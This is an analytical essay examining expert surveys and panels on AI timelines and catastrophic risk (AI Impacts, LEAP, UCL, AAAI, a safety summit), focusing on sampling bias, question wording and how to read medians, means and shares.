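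The latest of the three surveys closed on October 24, 2023, so its respondents had seen ChatGPT but none of the advances of 2024 to 2026. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, although the survey's milestone was stricter because it required the AI to solve the problem without further human input. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, lead author Katja Grace mentions a fourth survey, from 2024, whose results were still to come.

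In 2023, 15% of the people invited responded, and those who didn't may think differently. In particular, people who fear AI may have been keener to reply. To make this less likely, the organisers described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paid $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. They had first tested payment on a small group and found that it raised the response rate substantially.

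They also looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. These gaps probably had little effect on the results. Academics and people in industry gave the same median risk of extinction, for example, and women made up only about a tenth of both respondents and non-respondents. People in Asia were also less likely to reply, and respondents who had studied there expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest and gave a higher risk of extinction. A representative sample might therefore have been slightly more worried.

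Two other results are good evidence that the median extinction risk of 5% didn't come from worried AI safety specialists dominating the replies. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same median as everyone together. These results can't rule out every kind of bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

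Some critics suspected that unconcerned people gave up when they reached the questions about extinction. This could hardly have affected the 2023 results, because 95% of those who began the survey finished it. In 2022 only 73% did, so that year's answers about risk should be given less weight. Other critics objected that the funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both support work on AI risk. AI Impacts replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that it would be odd to pay respondents about $100,000 to reduce bias and then introduce bias to please the donors. The public, anonymised answers are a better safeguard, because anyone can use them to check the analysis.

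### How soon

The organisers used two definitions to measure timelines. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern whether automation is feasible, not whether employers adopt it, and exclude roles such as jury service that specifically call for a human.

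| Combined forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(Grace and colleagues also give 2136 for the 2016 forecast of FAOL.)

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To get these dates, the analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. A date of 2047 therefore doesn't mean that half the researchers expected HLMI by then. If one person gives a 90% chance of HLMI by 2047 and another gives 10%, their average is 50%, though neither thinks the chances are even.

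The 2023 forecast for FAOL is 69 years later than the one for HLMI, which makes little sense. A machine that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys. The organisers randomly assigned the two questions to different people (1,714 answered about HLMI in 2023, and 774 about FAOL), so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce the gap. But random assignment also means that the two groups should have held similar opinions, so the difference almost certainly comes from the questions.

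Grace and colleagues don't know which feature of the questions caused the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about FAOL first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job that would be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them how much each one involves. The last jobs they named fell most often into the category "Computer and Mathematical", which includes AI research.

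Scott Alexander had suggested something similar in 2017, discussing the first survey on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. The respondents expected AI research to be the last of the listed tasks and jobs to be automated, in about 80 years, and he wondered whether they knew its difficulties better than those of writing a bestseller. He concluded that AI experts as a group hardly had a firm opinion about dates, since "everything they say contradicts each other and quite often themselves."

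A smaller change in wording also changed the forecast dates. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, while the second group's implied a 50% chance by 2057. In the raw answers, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years, but the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%.

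The data don't show which wording best captures what people believe. But the organisers used the same mixture of wordings each time, so changes between surveys are more trustworthy than any single date. The forecast for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The new venues don't explain the jump, because in 2023 researchers from the original two conferences answered much like the rest. The comparison with 2016 is less clear-cut for narrower abilities. Of 18 tasks from the first survey, such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller, respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 than the 2016 respondents had.

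### A second analysis of the same answers

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), published by AI Impacts in December 2024, reanalyses the dates from the 2023 survey. It treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines the answers with equal weight. It also uses the median respondent at each date instead of the average. The resulting forecast gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

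He combined the two results mainly because readers were ignoring the one for FAOL. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date of 2047, one gave both dates, and none gave only the FAOL date of 2116.

Averaging the answers to the two questions into a combined date would make the result worse if one question was sensible and the other confusing, and nobody knows whether that was the case. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that combining the answers was an improvement, and had very low confidence in using the median instead of the mean. He was much more confident that a forecast should show how widely people disagree. A quarter of his respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, answers clustered near zero and near certainty,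 so a figure in the middle represents few people's views.

He therefore advised against quoting a single year. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts welcomed his work as an improvement on its own analysis, and it plans to use his code for future surveys. The reanalysis changes the estimate of how soon researchers expected full automation, but not the answers about danger, which came from separate questions.

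### How dangerous

Nearly every respondent in 2023 was asked to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existed and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person who reached the later part of the survey also answered one of three questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the medians and means for the extinction questions, and the journal article gives the shares.

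| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, if HLMI exists | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The three columns summarize the same answers in different ways. Suppose ten researchers give 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%. The median, halfway along the list, is 5%. The mean is 14.3%, because the few high answers pull it up. Four of the ten, or 40%, give at least 10%. These answers are invented, but they produce figures close to the real results in the last row. If the highest answer were 100% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 17.3% and the other two figures would stay the same.

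The median is the best guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The share of worried respondents shows that serious concern isn't confined to a few people, and the mean takes into account how worried the most worried respondents are. All three summarise opinions and don't measure the actual probability that AI will cause extinction. Those opinions range from zero to very high, so many of them must be far from the truth.

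The wording affected these answers too. The third row describes part of what the second row covers, because extinction from failing to control AI is one form of extinction caused by AI. Its probability therefore can't be higher, but its median was twice as high, and the same thing happened in 2022. A specific story about losing control may be easier to imagine than an unspecified disaster. In the first row, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have kept the mean down.

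Grace and colleagues cite a much more extreme case from a 2023 study by Karger and others. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI researchers who write "5%" may therefore simply mean "small". AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many respondents gave figures far above 5%, which are unlikely all to be attempts to express a tiny number. This is a fair reply, but nobody has repeated the experiment with AI researchers.

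AI Impacts accepts that the answers are not only about extinction. The questions also covered permanent disempowerment, and some respondents mentioned other disasters when explaining their answers. Saying that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of human extinction therefore overstates the survey's findings.

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Seniority made little difference, though 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field.

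Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the median probability stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016. Part of the fall may be due to the many people who didn't finish the 2022 survey, but there is no sign that earlier dates made the field as a whole more afraid.

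Other surveys from those years found somewhat less alarm. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and others, 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

The 2023 respondents were most often concerned about false information and the misuse of AI, rather than extinction. Asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same about the manipulation of public opinion. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their people, followed at 73% each. A powerful AI that causes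 a catastrophe because its goals are wrong ranked seventh. These results give a good deal of support to the critics who put present harms first, although the question doesn't separate how likely a harm is from how bad it would be.

### Whether to act now

The organisers showed researchers the basic case for concern, Russell's argument about wrong objectives. They then asked whether it pointed at an important problem, how valuable it was to work on that problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard the problem was.

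| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | 5% |
| Very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 54% |
| Less valuable to work on today than other AI problems | 63% | 30% |
| As valuable | 28% | 39% |
| More valuable | 8% | 31% |
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 70% |

In 2023, most respondents considered the problem very important, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, about the same as the 30% who thought it less valuable. In 2016, those who thought it less valuable had outnumbered those who thought it more valuable by more than seven to one.

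Alexander drew a similar distinction two years before Piper when he interpreted the 2016 answers. In that survey, 70% of respondents agreed that Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems. Alexander's charitable interpretation was that researchers found the danger plausible but didn't see much point in working on it yet. He also suspected that they had accepted the premises of a disturbing argument and were avoiding its conclusion. He disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend at the time.

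The last row of the table covers AI safety research in general, which is easier to support. The definition included any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, such as policy work and making algorithms easier for people to understand, so someone could want more of it without thinking about extinction. For half the 2023 respondents, the examples also included research on bias, which made no difference to their answers. Alexander counted 47% in favour of more research in the 2016 data (Grace and colleagues now give 49%) and guessed that the next survey might pass 50%. Support reached 68% in 2022. The rise is more impressive because the question was about increasing the current level of research, which was already far higher by 2023.

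Although many researchers wanted more safety research, they were divided on whether AI should slow down. In the 2023 survey, 675 respondents said what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred a slower pace (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That question was about the most advanced systems and offered the option of stopping, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

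In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", and only 17% said "not much" or "hardly at all". The question didn't specify whose concerns or which risks, so these answers don't necessarily mean that respondents dismissed the risks themselves. For example, a researcher could think that most people's fears come from films about killer robots and still give a 10% chance of extinction for other reasons.

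### How the answers fit the three views

No question in the surveys exactly matches the work-now, too-early or dismissive view. The closest measure of the dismissive view is the 5% of respondents, about 66 out of 1,322, who said Russell's argument does not point to a real problem. Another 9% said the problem was real but unimportant. Some of the 5% may fear other dangers from advanced AI, such as its use by terrorists, and some people outside the 5% may see an interesting technical problem in Russell's argument but no threat to humanity. Still, these numbers do not support the assumption that most AI researchers think nothing is wrong.

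The published shares give only a range for how many respondents hold the too-early view. At most 30% do, if holding it means thinking the problem less valuable to work on today. Some of them may think so because they consider the problem unreal or unimportant, and 14% of respondents gave one of those two answers. Even if all of that 14% were among the 30%, at least 16% of respondents considered the problem at least moderately important and still less valuable to work on now. The same calculation for 2016 gives at least 33%. The answers don't show why. A respondent might think AGI is too far off, the problem is too hard, or enough people are already working on it.

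How many researchers hold the work-now view depends on how it is defined. If it means thinking Russell's problem is more valuable to work on than other AI problems, 31% hold it. But Piper's phrase was only "we should be working on it", and researchers who consider the problem as valuable as others in the field presumably agree with that. Including them raises the share to 70%, compared with about 36% in 2016. This may be the most important change in the surveys, and it is easy to miss if one reads only that respondents did not generally think the problem more valuable than others.

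An analyst needs each person's answers to count how many people combine a particular date with a particular level of danger. Alexander said he didn't have those answers in 2017, so he made a rough calculation. He estimated that 50% of experts saw at least a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, that 40% thought an intelligence explosion would probably follow, and that 70% accepted Russell's point. He multiplied the three to get 14% who believed that AI might arrive soon, be superintelligent and be hostile, and said he was assuming that the three beliefs weren't opposed to each other.

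Multiplying the three shares requires the stronger assumption that holding one of the beliefs makes a person neither more nor less likely to hold the others. Without that assumption, anywhere from zero to 40% of people could hold all three beliefs. The first share is also doubtful, because it comes from averaging all respondents' curves, and a few very confident people can raise the average to 10% even if most respondents are below that.

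His question is hard to answer even with the raw data, because the organisers kept the survey short by giving each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023 only 299 people judged the argument for an intelligence explosion, and by chance only about 90 of them would also have given a date for HLMI and an opinion on Russell's argument. Comparing dates with estimates of danger is much easier, since nearly all of the 1,714 people who gave dates for HLMI also estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome, but Grace and colleagues don't report that comparison. Alexander wrote that earlier research had found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and thinking it dangerous.

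## What expert panels and surveys have found since 2025

AI Impacts drew a new sample of researchers for each of its surveys, so results could differ between surveys because different people answered or because people had learned more. The Forecasting Research Institute reduces this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2050 date for AGI used in earlier examples, began in June 2025 and answers new questions about once a month.

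*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), the institute's report on the first three survey waves, covers 339 experts. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Only 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute looked for people at the top of their fields instead of drawing names at random, so LEAP medians don't estimate what all AI researchers think. The institute also asks 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public the same questions.

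Most of the questions have answers that anyone can look up later, such as the share of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars provide in 2030. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, producing 1.7 million words in the first three waves.

Panellists' forecasts differed little by profession. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found statistically significant differences in 32 of them, when chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts disagreed much more. For example, the most confident quarter gave AI at least an 81% chance of substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while the least confident quarter gave it 30% or less. (The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved with AI in November 2026.) Overall, about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement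 between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### What the panel means by 2050

The AGI forecasts quoted earlier come from Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and forecast 2050 as the year of that agreement if it happens. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, but forecast 2047.

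The definition was the strict one described earlier, which compares the system with professionals at the 90th percentile. But in a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. That is a higher bar, so any panellist who had that version in mind would probably have given a later date.

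The institute asks what panellists will agree on, so it doesn't have to decide for itself whether AGI has arrived. But for the forecast to come true, someone must build AGI and most of the panel must recognise it. People already disagree about whether today's systems qualify, so the panel might not recognise AGI until years after it is built. The remaining 20% therefore covers futures in which AGI exists but most of the panel hasn't recognised it, as well as those in which nobody builds it this century. The institute has planned surveys only until 2028, so the 2050 vote is hypothetical.

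Wave 8 repeated a question that the panel had first answered nine months earlier. It uses forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale for the impact of technologies on society, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants' forecasts hardly changed, but about 15% rose by more than one point and 11% fell by more than one point. A survey with a new sample each time would have shown the small rise in the averages, but not that some people had lowered their forecasts.

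### A share of votes mistaken for a probability

The institute at first misreported the answers to an earlier question about the panel's future opinion. In Wave 1, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. They then predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The institute's report initially presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

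Two experts with very different beliefs could both have answered 23%. The first might be certain that progress will be moderate but that 23% of the panel will call it rapid, so she gives rapid progress almost no chance. The second might see a 23% chance of a leap so obvious that every panellist would call it rapid, and a 77% chance of progress so modest that none would. On average, she also expects 23% of the panel to call progress rapid, but for her 23% is also the probability that it will be rapid.

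Readers pointed out the mistake in November 2025. Within weeks the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors defended the question, arguing that asking about a later vote lets the institute reward accurate answers on a subject with no official statistics. The Wave 8 question about AGI avoids the error because it asked for the probability that a majority would agree.

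Critics also disliked having only three scenarios to choose from. Even in the slow one, AI completes about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, which one reader considered nearly AGI. The author replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Forecasts therefore differ partly because people disagree about what AI can do now.

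### How likely the panel thinks a catastrophe is

In Wave 9, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die before that period ends. Panellists answered separately for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

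| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the left-hand column, "slow" describes only the years before 2030. Nearly all of that column's 2% risk comes later, when AI may have advanced much further.

Calculating the panel's overall estimate from this table requires knowing how likely each scenario is. The 23% from Wave 1 can't be used for this because it is a predicted share of votes. If the risk under moderate progress falls between the risks under the other two scenarios, the overall figure for 2100 is between 2% and 10%, and the published medians don't narrow it further.

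The wording is also unclear about AI's role in the deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the event both "AI-related" and "directly caused by AI", but a nuclear war that a military AI's error helped to start might fit only the first description. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers that don't involve AI were also substantial. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. Neither figure is an estimate of how likely AI is to escape human control.

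The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public gave 35%. The experts most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The median expert also gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight largest economies now classed as democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

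A second group of experts gave estimates that look far higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts mentioned earlier, used the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and see how the group responded before they answer again. According to Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, these experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from each of 18 types of AI risk, if the world carries on as usual. In the study's results, all 24 types of risk were above 5%.

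The Delphi study's results differ from LEAP's 0.08% to 1% by 2030 mostly because the study used a much lower threshold, which a loss of $100 billion or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" would meet. LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a better comparison. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that such a disaster will come by 2031 if one happens by 2050. Combined with a 62% chance of one by 2050, that implies about a 16% chance by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25).

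Adding up the Delphi results doesn't give the total chance of a catastrophe, because the risks are not independent and a single disaster could count under several headings. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). That chance could be barely above 10% if a single disaster counted under all 18 headings. The two groups may therefore disagree much less than their figures suggest.

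In Wave 8 of LEAP, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Wave 10, held from June 16 to July 7, covered AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

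The gap of 1.15 million deaths a year can be roughly compared with the risk of catastrophe. The median forecast for the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is eight percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. A catastrophe means about 800 million deaths or more, so the higher risk adds at least 64 million expected deaths. Saving 1.15 million lives a year would take about 56 years to offset that. The comparison omits every other benefit, including a life expectancy in 2100 that the median expert puts ten years higher in the rapid scenario, so it can't show that slow progress is better. Someone could accept all of the panel's forecasts and still be undecided about how fast AI should advance.

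### Asking about methods and worries instead of probabilities

For a report published in 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 of its members for opinions but not forecasts. 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that many researchers think an important idea is missing, but it doesn't show when AGI will arrive, because someone might find the idea next year. When asked to choose a priority, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly, but this question didn't measure how dangerous they think AI is.

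The largest of the opinion surveys comes from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and leaves out people who think about AI's risks in other terms. Their main question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended.

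The survey went to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint archive since 2020, including social scientists and people who apply AI in other sciences. Respondents were not paid. The survey was open from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number of people invited. The stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began the survey. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The results were published later, but the responses predate the first reasoning models, as Tech Brew (2025) noted.

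In the 3,718 written answers, the most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by careless or inappropriate use, misinformation and job loss. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the attention AI safety gives to speculative, long-term risks. Karanam goes further, answering the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

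The data don't support that answer, because people can be concerned about something that isn't their greatest worry. A researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction might well name misinformation first, since it is already happening. Most of the AI Impacts respondents who thought extinction possible also saw deepfakes as a serious concern, but they would have had to leave one of these out if asked to name a single worry.

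The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%). Together with existential risk, these make up as much as 12% of the answers, more than any single category, though some answers may be in two of them and not all are about extinction. But the categories about how people use AI can be combined too, and nearly 25% of respondents mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. This still supports O'Donovan and colleagues' broader point that more researchers worry first about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself.

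Only about 52 people, 1.4% of the answers, said that nothing worried them. One wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." Researchers were still much more positive than the public. Some 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a British public survey. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a study in which Bao, Calice and Brossard sorted 2,352 AI scientists by their attitudes. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

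O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI was inevitable, without defining the term; 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting AGI apparently makes some researchers more afraid, others more eager, and perhaps some both.

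### Whether development should slow down

Three surveys appear to show growing support for a slowdown. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents wanted AI to progress more slowly over the next five years. Tech Brew reported that in the 2024 University College London survey, about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. On November 7, 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

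The questions were too different to establish a trend. Someone content with the present pace could disagree with "as quickly as possible", and "slowing or stopping" combines people who want a few more months of testing with people who want a ban. Sandle interprets the results to mean that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That would follow if the respondents came from across the field, but a majority for slowing down would be much less surprising if they had volunteered because the subject already worried them.

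Events in 2026 make a real change of opinion plausible, and some of the evidence comes from inside the companies. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Pachocki and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. They asked for the ability to slow down, which is weaker than asking for a slowdown. The petition can't show what share of employees agree, because it doesn't count those who disagreed or never saw it.

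### The same questions in a room of safety leaders

The highest estimates come from people who work on the risk. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, surveyed people who planned to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

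| Who answered | When | How dangerous (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI venues, 2023 | 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 | 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 2050, if the panel agrees by 2100 that AGI exists | 2% to 10% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, depending on progress to 2030 |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | 2033 | 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |

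Differences between the questions can't explain most of the gap in dates between the safety leaders and LEAP's experts. The summit's organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. Several respondents said they would have given an earlier date for office work alone, in one case by one to three years, so restricting the question to non-physical work, as LEAP did, would have widened the gap. Adding LEAP's requirements for cost, for every occupation and for the panel's agreement would have narrowed it, but those requirements would have to account for most of the 17 years.

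The summit's question about danger is close to the AI Impacts wording, but it doesn't mention AI, so the 25% includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and anything else that could end or permanently disempower humanity. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. LEAP's median expert attributes two thirds of catastrophes in a rapid world to AI. Even if AI accounted for only that share of the summit's 25%, the safety leaders' figure would be about 17%, more than three times the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey. The lowest answer at the summit was also 5%.

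Much of this is due to selection. People who think AI is harmless, or that AGI is a century away, rarely become leaders in existential risk, and the organisers acknowledged that their respondents were self-selected. Critics added that the invitations favoured one school of thought within AI safety. The safety leaders may still be right, and a one-time survey can't show whether they formed their high estimates by studying the subject or took it up because they already thought the risk was high.

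LEAP shows more clearly how much answers depend on who is asked, because everyone answered the same question in the same few weeks. Experts put the chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050 at 62% and superforecasters put it at 70%, while the public's estimate was just over half the experts'. These differences are smaller than the fivefold gap between conference authors and safety leaders, but that gap also reflects two years of news and a change in the question's wording.

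Unlike Grace and colleagues, the summit's organisers published a comparison of each person's date for AGI with their estimate of the danger. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. Dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (0.25²), and with 59 people even that could be chance. The range of dates was also narrow. Nobody at the summit gave a date later than 2045 for an even chance of AGI, so the comparison doesn't cover people who expect it in 2080.

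The attendees' AGI dates were more closely related to what they wanted done. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. The group as a whole leaned slightly towards less, while 43 of the 59 wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. When they chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. A person can therefore put the risk at 25%, expect AGI within a decade and still prefer to fund policy work and advocacy over more technical safety research. These preferences concern additional spending, so they don't mean that the attendees considered existing technical work a waste.

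## What interviews, informal polls and public statements can show

Most descriptions of what AI experts think come from informal methods rather than surveys. A writer talks to colleagues, asks an audience to raise their hands, telephones a few researchers, or collects P(doom) figures from interviews and social media. Piper's two groups of experts came from informal polling. Such polling is quick and can bring out reasons that a questionnaire would miss, but the method largely determines who answers.

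| Method | Who answers | Who is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Asking colleagues | People who share an employer, a field and often an opinion of AI | Researchers in other fields and countries |
| A show of hands | People who chose to attend and can see how others vote | Anyone who thought the event not worth their time |
| A reporter's calls | People the reporter has heard of, if they call back | Researchers with no public profile or no strong opinion |
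| A list of P(doom) figures | Well-known people willing to give a number | People who think such a number is meaningless |

Very small polls can also mislead by chance. Return, a technology publication owned by Blaze Media, asked six people by what year they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. If experts as a whole were evenly divided on whether that year falls before or after 2050, at least five of six chosen at random would still fall on the same side about 22% of the time (14/64). Editors also seldom choose people at random. Return's six included the economist Robin Hanson, whose answer in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* was 2150, about a century later than the combined forecast for HLMI in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

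### Two early polls with very different answers

In 2011 Alexander Kruel began emailing academics to ask when AI would match people and whether it might wipe them out. *Interview series on risks from AI* reproduces his email, in which he said he was not a journalist and was writing for the community blog LessWrong. He addressed each recipient as a noted expert, but not all of them had thought much about the subject. Gowers, one of the recipients, wrote in 2026 that until recently he had worried more about climate change and had thought much less about extinction from AI.

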